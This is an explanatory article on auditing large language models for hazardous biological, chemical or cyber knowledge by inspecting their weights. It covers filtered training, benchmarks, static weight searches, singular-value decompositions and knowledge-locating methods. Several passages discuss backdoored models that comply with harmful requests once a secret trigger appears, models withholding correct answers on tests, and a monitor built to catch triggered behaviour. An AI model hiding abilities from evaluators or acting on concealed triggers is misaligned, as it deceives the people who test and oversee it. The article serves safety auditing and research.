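# Detecting hazardous knowledge in AI models from their weights alone

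## What the auditor is asked to show, and what counts as running the model

A trained large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which together with the network's design determine how the model responds to any text. Detecting hazardous knowledge from the weights alone means examining that file, without asking the model any questions, to find out whether the model has learned things that would help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Government testers might want to do this, as might platforms that host other people's models and researchers who doubt a developer's claim to have made a model safer. The need is most urgent for open-weight models, because anyone can download their files and no developer can recall them.

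Kimi K3.1 Pro is a recent example. The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced it in late October 2026 and put the weights on the hosting site Hugging Face in early November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights. It is also close to the best models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December.

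Moonshot says that it cut cyberattack material from its model's training before release. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the cuts covered both the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practises for reward, and left general coding skills in place. The company then compared two builds on its own test. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a commentary on the announcement, explains that the model receives the source code of software such as the Linux kernel, a short hint and the compiled program, and has to exploit a recently disclosed flaw to run arbitrary code. A build trained with the material left in solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the released build.

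These figures come from separate builds, not from one model before and after treatment. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports a score of 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. Training without the cuts raised the score by 57.2 points and training with them raised it by 47.7, so the cuts reduced the gain by about a sixth. Either the filter missed much of the relevant material or this kind of hacking depends mostly on general programming skill, and the scores do not show which.

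An outsider who holds only the published files could confirm the architecture and the number of parameters. The files contain no record of the training data, so nobody can tell from them which documents Moonshot left out. The build on Hugging Face is also not the 90.5% build. An outsider could compare the published weights with those of Kimi K3, which are also public, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3". The match is imperfect, though. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, notes that Moonshot replaced some of K3's attention layers with a sparser type, and a redesigned layer may have no exact counterpart to subtract.

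The shared ancestry also limits what the cuts can have achieved. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not repeat the first and largest stage of training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in that stage and that developers find it hard to remove later. Whatever K3 had learned about attacking software in that first stage was presumably still in the weights when the filtered training began.

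### Present, added or removed

An auditor might want to know whether K3.1 Pro has knowledge useful for cyberattacks, whether the training after K3 added such knowledge, or whether an intervention removed it. People conflate these questions, but they require different evidence.

To show that hazardous knowledge is present, the auditor examines a single model, and it does not matter where the knowledge came from. To show that fine-tuning added the knowledge, the auditor also needs the earlier model, and a negative answer does not rule out hazardous knowledge that the earlier model already contained. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026), which screens add-ons for image generators, limits itself to this second type of question. It tests whether someone trained the add-on directly on material from a harmful category and excludes harm that arises when users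 combine several add-ons.

Removal usually refers to unlearning, which means further training or editing of a finished model to take out specified knowledge. An auditor of unlearning compares the model before and after, and has to show that the knowledge is gone, not just that the weights have changed. Moonshot instead removed documents and tasks from the training, and its account does not describe taking knowledge out of existing weights. An outside auditor would need the build that Moonshot trained without these cuts to measure their effect.

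The word "knowledge" can also mean several things. A model may know the vocabulary of a topic, linking the names of several nerve agents with one another and with the word "toxic", as almost any model trained on encyclopedias and newspapers will. It may know facts, such as which enzyme those agents block. Carrying out a procedure requires much more, since the model must put many steps in order and recover when one fails. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested for this in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the testers gave K3 a foothold in a simulated, deliberately vulnerable corporate network, and that the model completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts.

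Willingness to answer is separate from all of these, because a model can contain a fact and refuse to state it. For open-weight models, a refusal is weak evidence of anything, because users can train it away. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of published text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

Most research on hazardous knowledge in language models uses the same stand-in for it, a 2024 benchmark called WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so guessing scores 25%. Its makers chose questions close to dangerous knowledge and left out those they judged too sensitive to publish. A high score therefore shows that a model knows facts a weapons project would draw on, but not that it could guide someone through the project. The score also comes from running the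 model, so researchers who check a weight-reading method against WMDP are comparing it with a behavioural test.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it looks up a row of several thousand numbers in a table called the embedding matrix. This list of numbers then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so the list is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the list into a score for every token that could come next.

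A layer has two main blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text: some of its matrices decide which earlier tokens are relevant to the current one, others decide what to copy from them, and an output matrix writes the result into the residual stream. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Written *h* for the residual stream at one position, and leaving out some rescaling steps, its action is

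*h* ← *h* + *W*_down · φ(*W*_up · *h*)

where *W*_up and *W*_down are matrices and φ is a simple function that damps some values and lets others through. The intermediate values, of which there are typically several times as many as there are entries in *h*, are the neurons. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, concentrate on *W*_down and the attention output matrix because these two write directly into the residual stream.

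K3.1 Pro uses a variant of this design called a mixture of experts, in which a layer contains many MLP blocks and a small selector picks a few of them for each token. Processing any one token uses about 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion weights, or under 4%.

Pretraining sets most of the weights' content. The model reads trillions of tokens, learns to predict each next one, and picks up grammar, facts and skills along the way. Fine-tuning is any later, usually much smaller, round of training, for example on instructions or on a specialist subject. If *W*_base is a matrix before fine-tuning and *W*_post the same matrix afterwards, the weight difference is

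Δ*W* = *W*_post − *W*_base

Many people fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that uses fewer computing resources. It leaves the original matrix unchanged and learns Δ*W* as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the full difference has about 16.8 million entries, while two thin matrices of width 16 have about 131,000 in total, less than one per cent as many. The resulting file, called a LoRA adapter, is small enough to share by itself, and anyone with the base model can attach it.

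Any matrix turns an input list of numbers into an output list, and this action can be broken down into simple channels. Each channel responds to one direction in the input, produces one direction in the output, and has a strength. The paired directions are called singular vectors, and the strengths are called singular values. If a few channels are much stronger than the rest, they summarize most of what the matrix does, and an auditor can examine those instead of millions of entries. An adapter of width 16 has at most 16 such channels per matrix, however large the matrix is.

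### Levels of access

"Without running the model" can mean several things. The kinds of examination range from those that use only the file to those that alter the model.

| Level | What the auditor does | What passes through the model |
|---|---|---|
| Static inspection | Multiplies, subtracts or decomposes the weight matrices | Nothing |
| Synthetic-input probing | Records the internal response to random noise | Noise, with no prompt and no finished output |
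| Activation probing | Reads the internal states while the model processes text | Real text, with the answers ignored |
| Behavioural testing | Sets questions or tasks and judges the outputs | Prompts, which the model answers |
| Further training | Fine-tunes the model, then tests it again | Training examples, then prompts |

Behavioural testing is the only level in the table that outsiders can routinely carry out without the weights, using a company's app or programming interface. Further training is on the list because users can modify an open-weight model themselves. Casper and colleagues argue that realistic evaluation must include such tampering, and add that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. This also makes the auditor's job harder, because they must judge whether the extra training uncovered knowledge the model already had or added it.

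Only static inspection works strictly from the weights alone, and many methods labelled "weight-based" also run the model. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether harmful specialization is detectable "from weights alone", but their method sends many samples of random noise through the adapted image model and averages the internal responses. Although this needs no prompt and produces no image, it still runs the model, so it belongs under synthetic-input probing.

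Zhong and Raghunathan's method combines static inspection with running the model. They compute the singular vectors of Δ*W* by arithmetic on the two files, which is static inspection. Their monitor then compares these directions with the model's activations as the model processes users' text, and raises an alarm when the match falls outside the normal range. The evidence that a particular input has set off a particular behaviour therefore comes from activations, so a detection rate for the whole system doesn't measure what the static step could find by itself.

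### Reasons for not running the model

The strongest reason to avoid behavioural testing is legal. Suriyakumar and colleagues study models that people have adapted to produce sexual abuse images of children. In several jurisdictions, including the United States, attempting to generate such an image is illegal whatever the tester's purpose, even if the attempt fails. For bioweapons and cyberattacks, they mention lesser obstacles. Reviewing the outputs puts a strain on reviewers, and too few experts are able to judge them. These obstacles make behavioural testing slow and expensive but don't rule it out.

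Hosting platforms also receive too many uploads to put each one through a careful round of expert questioning. According to the same paper, the image-model site CivitAI has reported hundreds of thousands of new LoRA adapters in a single month. Text models are fewer, but Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B alone on Hugging Face in July 2025. With K3.1 Pro, the problem is hardware. Its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16-bit precision by 问舟's figures, and serving a model of that size requires a cluster of specialized processors, whereas an auditor can load and decompose its matrices one at a time.

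Tests also reveal only how a model responds to the prompts the tester tries. Someone may have trained the model to behave normally until a secret string of characters, called a trigger, appears in the prompt, and then to comply with any request. An evaluator who does not know the trigger could ask thousands of questions and see nothing wrong. A low score does not always show that the model lacks the knowledge either, since it may be withholding correct answers. If the training that installed such behaviour left a recognizable mark on the weights, an auditor might find it without guessing the trigger.

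The hope of detecting hazardous knowledge from weights alone is partly justified, because the information is in the file. Given the architecture and the rule for splitting text into tokens, the weights fix the probability of every possible next token after every possible input. A behavioural test only samples from these responses. A model in use may also have access to a search engine or documents, and so give answers that its weights do not contain, but that material reaches the model as part of its input.

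The weights are hard to interpret. No entry in a matrix is labeled "chemistry". A fact may depend on many matrices, one matrix may contribute to many facts, and the function φ makes the effect of a given weight change with the input. A model may also know things that were not in any training document. Casper and colleagues cite work in which language models inferred general facts from scattered pieces of information. Researchers know exactly what arithmetic a transformer performs, but they have to discover by experiment which patterns in the weights correspond to knowledge.

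## Searching one model's weights for a topic

Suppose an auditor has only the file for one model and wants to know whether it contains anything about nerve agents. The simplest idea is to search the weights for a word, as one would search a document. This is possible because many of the vectors (lists of numbers) in a transformer's matrices contain as many numbers as the vector that represents a word, and the model uses both in the same residual stream. The auditor can therefore calculate how closely any of these vectors matches the one for "sarin", but establishing what a close match means is much harder.

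### Weight vectors as lists of words

Each neuron in an MLP block has one row of *W*_up, written *k*ᵢ, and one column of *W*_down, written *v*ᵢ. The block adds the following sum to the residual stream *h*:

Σᵢ *m*ᵢ *v*ᵢ, where *m*ᵢ = φ(*k*ᵢ · *h*)

The row *k*ᵢ determines how strongly the neuron responds, and the column *v*ᵢ is the vector it then adds. Researchers call the rows keys and the columns values, by analogy with a lookup table.

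The model's final matrix scores each word *w* by multiplying the residual stream by that word's vector, *e*_w. Ignoring later layers, one neuron therefore changes the score of *w* by *m*ᵢ(*e*_w · *v*ᵢ). Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, point out that only *m*ᵢ depends on the input. The weights fix the other factor, *e*_w · *v*ᵢ, so anyone can use it to rank the vocabulary for each neuron without running the model. For one neuron in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the top-ranked words include drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar and sushi.

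Most lists are less tidy. Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look at the top 30 words for 280 values from two models and mark any pattern shared by at least four words. In GPT-2, 37% of the words belonged to some pattern, and in a model trained on Wikipedia articles 55% did. The students also found patterns in lists made from random vectors with the same average and spread as the real values, covering 16% of the words for GPT-2 and 23% for the Wikipedia model. People evidently see topics in noise, so one neuron's list is weak evidence even if its words seem to share a topic. The gap between real and random values was proportionally wider for patterns of meaning, as opposed to grammar. In GPT-2, these covered 24.9% of the words for real values and 4% for random ones.

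Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extend this reading to the keys and to the attention matrices. Keys need an extra step, because the model never adds them to the residual stream. Let *E* be the embedding matrix, with one row per word, and let *F* be a matrix that undoes it, so that *FEh* = *h*. Then

*k* · *h* = (*F*ᵀ*k*) · (*Eh*)

The left side is what the neuron computes. The right side is the same number, written as a comparison between two lists with one entry per word, so *F*ᵀ*k* serves as the key's word list. In practice, Dar and colleagues replace *F* with the transpose *E*ᵀ, which reduces the list to *Ek*. They chose the transpose, although it is not a true inverse, because people read only the top of such a list. The top entries represented the whole vector badly with the standard exact inverse, but reasonably well with the transpose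 in GPT-2 medium.

The method also ignores biases and layer normalization. Biases are constants that the model adds after a multiplication, and without them an auditor cannot tell how easily a neuron fires. Layer normalization rescales the residual stream before a block uses it. The usual version also subtracts the average and multiplies each entry by its own learned factor, which changes the vector's direction. Dar and colleagues leave layer normalization out on the ground that it changes only the vector's length, which is only roughly true. The method is simplest to apply when a model uses the same word vectors for input and output, as GPT-2 does. When a model has separate tables, it makes more sense to compare keys with the input table and values with the output table.

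Dar and colleagues also searched GPT-2 medium's values by topic. They averaged the vectors for a few related words, such as "cm", "kg" and "inches", and ranked the values by how well they matched the average. This found values related to measurements, animals and programming. They chose these examples to illustrate the idea, so the results do not show how often such a search fails.

### The static search

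Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, turned the topic search into an experiment. Their method starts with a query word, such as "CEO", and takes its vector *e* from the embedding matrix. If the query consists of several tokens, it pools their vectors. It then compares *e* with every vector *p* of one type, for example every key in every layer, using cosine similarity:

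*s*(*e*, *p*) = (*e* · *p*) / (|*e*| |*p*|)

This is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The search returns the *K* vectors with the highest scores:

*Q*(*e*) = top-*K* { *s*(*e*, *p*) : *p* is a row of *W*_up in any layer }

For example, suppose the vector for "CEO" is *e* = (2, 1, 2), which has length 3, and the model has three keys.

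| Key | Length | *e* · *p* | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = (1, 2, 2) | 3 | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 | 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89 |
| *b* = (6, −6, 3) | 9 | 12 − 6 + 6 = 12 | 12 / (3 × 9) = 0.44 |
| *c* = (1, −2, 0) | 2.24 | 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 | 0 |

With *K* = 1, the search returns *a*. Dar and colleagues rank by the plain product *e* · *p*, which would put *b* first only because *b* is long.

The steps so far inspect the weights without running the model. To test whether the selected vectors matter, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues set them to zero, which switches off the corresponding neurons apart from any bias. They then ask the model questions on the target topic and control questions on another topic, and repeat the test after zeroing the same number of randomly chosen vectors. If the search has found the right vectors, zeroing them should lower the target score much more than it lowers the control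 score, and much more than zeroing random vectors does.

### The CEO experiment

In the main target task, the model had to name the chief executive of each of 500 companies from the S&P 500 share index. The control task was to name national capitals. The table gives the scores after Armengol-Estapé and colleagues zeroed 2% of the keys in each model.

| Model (parameters) | CEO questions, keys nearest "CEO" removed | CEO questions, random keys removed | Capitals, keys nearest "CEO" removed |
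|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium (355M) | 41.4% | 83.1% | 88.4% |
| OPT-1.3B | 18.5% | 86.8% | 98.1% |
| OPT-6.7B | 7.2% | 86.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 13.6% | 75.9% | 70.8% |
| OPT-66B | 23.7% | 90.5% | 81.8% |
| Bloom-176B | 15.0% | 87.3% | 99.2% |

These percentages are presumably shares of the answers each intact model got right, since GPT-2 medium is very unlikely to have named 83% of all the chief executives correctly.

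In every model, removing the keys nearest to "CEO" damaged the CEO task far more than removing random keys did. The effect shows no clear trend with model size. It was much the same in two versions of OPT-1.3B that had been instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests), which is encouraging because an auditor will usually have a tuned model. OPT-6.7B gives the cleanest result. GPT-NeoX-20B's result is less clean because removing the CEO keys also lowered its score on capitals by nearly a third, while removing random keys lowered that score by only 4%. OPT-66B's control scores are hard to interpret because they are all 8/11 or 9/11, which suggests that they are based on very few questions.

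The search is less precise than the results for capitals suggest. In OPT-6.7B, 2% of the keys is about 10,000 vectors. National capitals are also an easy control, because they have little to do with companies. When Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tried other control tasks on the five smaller models, the average control score fell by 30 to 40% at the same level of removal. The score for stock tickers, the abbreviations that exchanges use for companies, fell the most, by about 50%. When they searched for tickers instead, removing the keys they found lowered the CEO score by about 70%. The search seems to find a broad region related to companies rather than a store of chief executives' names.

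It is also unclear what the removal destroyed. A key makes its neuron respond when the residual stream resembles it, so keys that match the word "CEO" may be how the model recognizes that a question is about chief executives. If so, zeroing them would stop the model from answering even if the names were still in other weights. The capitals task can't show whether the removal erased the names or the model's ability to recognize the topic, because its questions don't involve CEOs. A better control would be questions that mention CEOs but don't require the model to know who they are, such as what the abbreviation stands for.

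Armengol-Estapé and colleagues ran the same search on values, the vectors that the neurons write. In OPT-1.3B, zeroing the 1% of values nearest to "CEO" cut the CEO score to 57% and left the capitals score at 97%. In OPT-6.7B, it cut the CEO score to zero, but it also cut the capitals score to 3%. Removing random values left the capitals score at 99%, so the search had found vectors the model needed for almost everything. With the ticker query, the same model kept its full score on capitals. An auditor cannot tell from the cosine similarities whether zeroing the values a search finds will also damage unrelated knowledge.

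### Toxic language

A second study by the same team is closer to safety work because it looks for a type of behaviour rather than a set of facts. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues averaged the vectors of 24 offensive words to build the query. They then zeroed the nearest vectors in OPT-1.3B, its two instruction-tuned versions and OPT-6.7B. They gave the models 600 prompts designed to elicit toxic text and used an automatic classifier to judge the results.

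Zeroing 1% of the values reduced toxic output by more than 35%, while zeroing random values had no effect and zeroing keys made no significant difference. But keys had given cleaner results in the CEO experiment, so an auditor could not have known beforehand which type of vector to search.

The team also checked whether the models could still handle ordinary text, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. At 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 31.8 to 49.0 on toxic prompts and from 11.2 to 15.1 on Wikipedia, so most of the damage was to toxic text, as the team intended. For OPT-6.7B, perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 8.6 to 64.1. A low toxicity score means little at that level because the model can hardly write at all.

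Armengol-Estapé and colleagues suggest that larger models may share their neurons among more general functions, or that an average of offensive words is a poor query at that scale. A poor toxicity query cannot be the whole explanation, because the CEO search on OPT-6.7B's values used a single harmless word and still ruined the model's knowledge of capitals. The researchers did not run the toxicity study on any larger model.

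### What a match needs to be compared with

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew before searching that the model had the knowledge. An auditor does not know this and cannot tell from the search, because it always returns the nearest vectors. If key *a* were missing from the small example above, the search would return *b*, with a similarity of 0.44. The method has no similarity threshold below which a topic counts as absent.

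A threshold could come from a null distribution, the range of scores to expect when there is nothing to find. The crudest version assumes that the vectors point in random directions. OPT-6.7B has about 524,000 keys of 4,096 numbers each. The cosine similarity between two random vectors of that length is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, and the best of 524,000 such matches will be around 0.07. A top score of 0.07 would therefore be no evidence that the model's weights encode the topic. The best match expected by chance rises with the number of vectors, so a mixture-of-experts model, with its many MLP blocks, needs a higher threshold.

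However, almost any real word will probably beat the random threshold, because trained weights are not random. Word vectors tend to share a common direction, which is why Dar and colleagues subtract the average before searching. A fairer baseline would be the results of hundreds of unrelated queries of similar frequency on the same model. If "sarin" matched no better than "saffron", the match would not be evidence that the model knows about chemical weapons. The removal test needs the same kind of baseline. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues compare their results mainly with random removal, but the collapse of OPT-6.7B suggests that vectors near a real word can matter more to the model than random ones for reasons unrelated to the topic. Zeroing the vectors nearest to an unrelated word would test for this.

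Even a match well above both thresholds might show only that the model has learned the word. To show that the search detects knowledge, researchers would need pairs of models that differ only in whether their training data covered the topic. With enough pairs, they could set a threshold and measure how often the search misses the topic and how often it raises a false alarm. The model trained without the topic would still need to have learned the vocabulary, because otherwise the search could distinguish the two models by vocabulary alone. Each pair is expensive because it requires two pretraining runs.

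Hazardous subjects are also hard to express as queries. "CEO" is common and has its own token, but the name of a rare compound or pathogen usually splits into several tokens that also occur in many unrelated words. The average of those tokens may not represent the compound or pathogen. A procedure is even harder to express, since each word in its description may be harmless.

### Singular vectors without a query

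An auditor can search without choosing a query by decomposing a weight matrix into its singular vectors and looking up the words nearest to each. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues cite Millidge and Black, who tried this in 2022 and concluded that the results were highly interpretable. The singular vectors with the largest singular values might reveal a topic the auditor had not thought to search for.

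Individual directions are not always meaningful. The decomposition forces them to be at right angles, but a model's concepts need not be. If two directions have nearly equal strengths, a tiny change in the weights can mix them, so their word lists may blend unrelated topics. The number of singular directions is also limited by the matrix's smaller dimension, and a model may represent many more concepts than that.

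Singular values, at least, have a proper null in the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the singular values of a matrix of random numbers. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares trained matrices from BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B with this law. For a 4,096 × 16,384 matrix whose entries have standard deviation *s*, the law puts nearly all singular values between 64*s* and 192*s*. A value well outside that range is a sign that training has changed the matrix. Some types of matrix in these models departed far from the law, while others stayed close to their random starting point. An auditor can use this comparison to find where training changed the weights, but not to identify which topic the changes concern.

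*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) comes closer to an audit for unwanted content. The method computes the singular vectors of the final matrix, which takes five lines of code and doesn't require running the model. Miyashita applied it to GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Some of Qwen's vectors grouped words that Miyashita judged unfit to publish. These vectors came from pretraining, and later alignment training did not remove them. The method also found a known "glitch token", which makes models behave oddly, in GPT-OSS-120B. However, the final matrix has a row for every word, and words that occur in similar texts tend to get similar rows, so any subject the training data covered is likely to produce clusters. A cluster of toxin names would therefore show only that the model has learned the vocabulary.

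An appendix to *Watch the Weights* tests the single-model approach more strictly. Zhong and Raghunathan normally decompose the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's, but in this test they decomposed the fine-tuned weights directly. They used five models that other researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests whenever a secret trigger appears. With the base model subtracted, their monitor had caught 99 to 100% of the triggered prompts in all five, with a false positive rate below 2%. Without the subtraction, and with a false positive rate of about 10%, the results were as follows.

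| Model | Triggered completions flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| trojan1 | 7.4% | 9.7% |
| trojan2 | 100.0% | 9.7% |
| trojan3 | 45.1% | 9.8% |
| trojan4 | 43.1% | 10.1% |
| trojan5 | 100.0% | 9.7% |

For trojan1, the monitor flagged triggered completions less often than harmless text. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the main cause is noise left over from the models' random initialization. An auditor with one file could not tell whether it resembled trojan1 or trojan5 without already having the trigger. The test also concerned a behaviour added by fine-tuning and used activations from real prompts, so even the two perfect scores don't show that singular vectors alone reveal a topic.

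### Gated layers and newer decompositions

The models in the 2024 search experiments are now old, and their design differs from that of current models in a way that affects the method. Most recent language models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two input rows instead of one. Its response is

*m*ᵢ = φ(*g*ᵢ · *h*) × (*u*ᵢ · *h*)

where *g*ᵢ is a row of an extra gate matrix and *u*ᵢ is a row of *W*_up. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues say that the framework they took from Dar and colleagues does not handle the common gated design, SwiGLU, without changes, and they did not test Llama. It is no longer obvious which row to treat as the key, since the neuron responds strongly only when both products are large. The second product can also be negative, and then the neuron subtracts its value vector instead of adding it. A value that points directly away from "sarin" could therefore promote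 the word as strongly as one that points towards it. A search that keeps only the highest similarities would miss it, although an auditor could easily rank by absolute size instead.

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, provide some evidence from Llama-7B, which has gated layers. They took 3,141 questions for which the correct answer was already among the model's ten most likely answers, zeroed ten selected neurons for each question, and ran the model again. The average probability of the correct answer was 21.5% before zeroing. It fell to 18.1% when they chose neurons only by how high the answer ranked in each neuron's word list. It fell to 13.0% when they multiplied this ranking by how strongly the neuron responded to the question, and to 9.2% with their best method, which also uses the model's internal state. Choosing neurons from the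 weights alone therefore had a little over a quarter of the best method's effect, even though the researchers supplied the correct answer. Many neurons promote the same word, such as "Paris", and finding out which of them respond to a particular question requires running the model.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved from searching for words to breaking the matrices into better parts. *Beyond Components*, by Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), splits attention heads and MLPs into singular directions and finds several independent computations within a single component. It tests this on standard exercises such as working out which of two people in a sentence received something. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, which Xue and Andrzejak presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, decomposes the MLP matrices and describes this as needing less computation than training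 a second network to interpret the first. In August 2026 the company Aquin Labs applied a tiled version of the decomposition to Gemma-2-2B in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*. Together with Miyashita's analysis of a 120-billion-parameter model, these papers show that researchers can decompose the weights of large and modern models. They mostly aim to explain how a model computes something it is known to do, so they do not supply the missing comparison between models with and without knowledge of a topic.

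Parameter decomposition, a more ambitious method, writes all of a network's weights as a sum of components and looks for a set in which each component is simple and only a few matter for any one input. A component can span several matrices, so in principle it could capture a fact that no single row or singular vector contains. Zhong and Raghunathan cite two versions from 2025, by Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues. However, finding out which components matter for an input requires running the network on it, so this is not static inspection. *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026), a paper on making the approach scale, likewise ties its components to the model's activations. The choice of text therefore limits what an auditor can find. If no passage about nerve agents goes through the model, a component that matters only for nerve agents will appear to do nothing.

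## Whether knowledge sits in identifiable weights

Searching a model's weights for knowledge of a topic only makes sense if the model keeps that knowledge in particular weights. Researchers have disagreed about whether it does since 2021, partly because they use "located" for three different claims. The storage claim is that training recorded a fact in certain weights, so restoring those weights to their earlier values would remove it. The use claim is that certain parts of the network matter when the model produces the answer. The editing claim is that changing certain weights changes the answer.

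The weights that store a fact can differ from the weights a model uses to recall it, and from the weights that can be edited to change its answer. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin". Zeroing the embedding for "Ireland" would ruin the answer, so the model uses those weights, but the link to Dublin may be stored elsewhere. Someone could also train a late layer to push strongly towards "Cork" whenever Ireland comes up. The model would then answer "Cork", although the weights that produce "Dublin" had not changed. An auditor mainly wants to know where the knowledge is stored, but nearly all the experiments test which weights are used or can be edited.

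### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a handful of MLP neurons express each fact. They studied BERT-base, an early model that fills in blanks and has 36,864 neurons. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they ran the model and recorded each neuron's response, *m*. They then raised that response from zero to *m* in 20 steps and measured how steeply the probability *P* of the correct answer rose at each step. The neuron's score is

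score = *m* × ∫₀¹ *P*′(α*m*) dα

where *P*′ is the slope. Written this way, the score equals *P*(*m*) − *P*(0), the probability the model would lose if the neuron were switched off. It is a measure of use, and nobody can compute it without a prompt and a run of the model.

A neuron might score highly because of a prompt's grammar, so Dai and colleagues wrote each fact in about nine ways on average and kept only the neurons that scored well on most of the wordings. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, though that figure is partly a choice, since they adjusted the cut-off until the average fell between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative, with two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, sharing 1.23 neurons on average and two facts of different types sharing 0.09.

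When Dai and colleagues zeroed the neurons they had linked to a fact, the probability of the correct answer fell by 29% on average, and doubling those neurons' responses raised it by 31%. When they instead chose neurons for responding strongly to the prompt, both changes were under 2%. The first set of neurons matters to the answer, but it can't be the only place the fact is stored, because the correct answer kept about 71% of its original probability without it.

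### Causal tracing and ROME

Most of BERT's knowledge neurons were in its top layers. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) instead located facts in the MLP blocks of the middle layers. They used causal tracing, which runs the model on the same prompt three times. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) illustrate this method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

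In the first run, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%, and the researchers save all its internal states. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.1%. In the third, they add the same noise but put back a few of the saved states, for example the MLP outputs of several neighbouring layers at one word. The tracing effect is the probability this recovers:

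effect = *P*(Seattle | noise, restored states) − *P*(Seattle | noise)

A large effect means that the restored states carried information about the answer. It does not show which weights store that information, because the information may have entered the residual stream earlier.

Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion with an editing method called ROME (rank-one model editing). ROME treats the matrix *W*_down of one MLP block as a lookup table. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, a 2024 paper that applies ROME to a different type of model, sets out the steps. The editor runs the model and records the input to *W*_down at the last word of the subject, *k*\*. Gradient descent, which adjusts numbers step by step towards a goal, then finds an output *v*\* that would make the model give a new answer of the editor's choice. Finally, the editor changes the matrix so that *k*\*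 produces *v*\*. The simplest such change is

Δ*W* = (*v*\* − *W* *k*\*) *k*\*ᵀ / (*k*\*ᵀ *k*\*)

Multiplying *W* + Δ*W* by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*, and any input at right angles to *k*\* produces the same output as before. ROME also uses statistics from a large body of text to limit damage to other facts. Applying the edit takes only matrix arithmetic, but finding *k*\* and *v*\* requires running the model.

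Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 facts in GPT-2 XL and 2,000 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning changed every target answer in GPT-J but also made nearly 90% of the answers about similar subjects wrong. ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases and mostly left answers about other subjects unchanged. The edits generalized best when made at the 18th layer, which matched the causal tracing results. The team concluded that it had found where the facts were stored.

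### Edits that succeed in the wrong layer

That agreement was between averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked it fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They measured the tracing effect for each fact, applied ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers, and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible rise in the new answer's probability that it achieved. If tracing finds where a fact is stored and editing overwrites it there, edits should work best where the tracing effect is large.

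Causal tracing, which estimates where a model stores a fact, does not predict which layers are best to edit to change that fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

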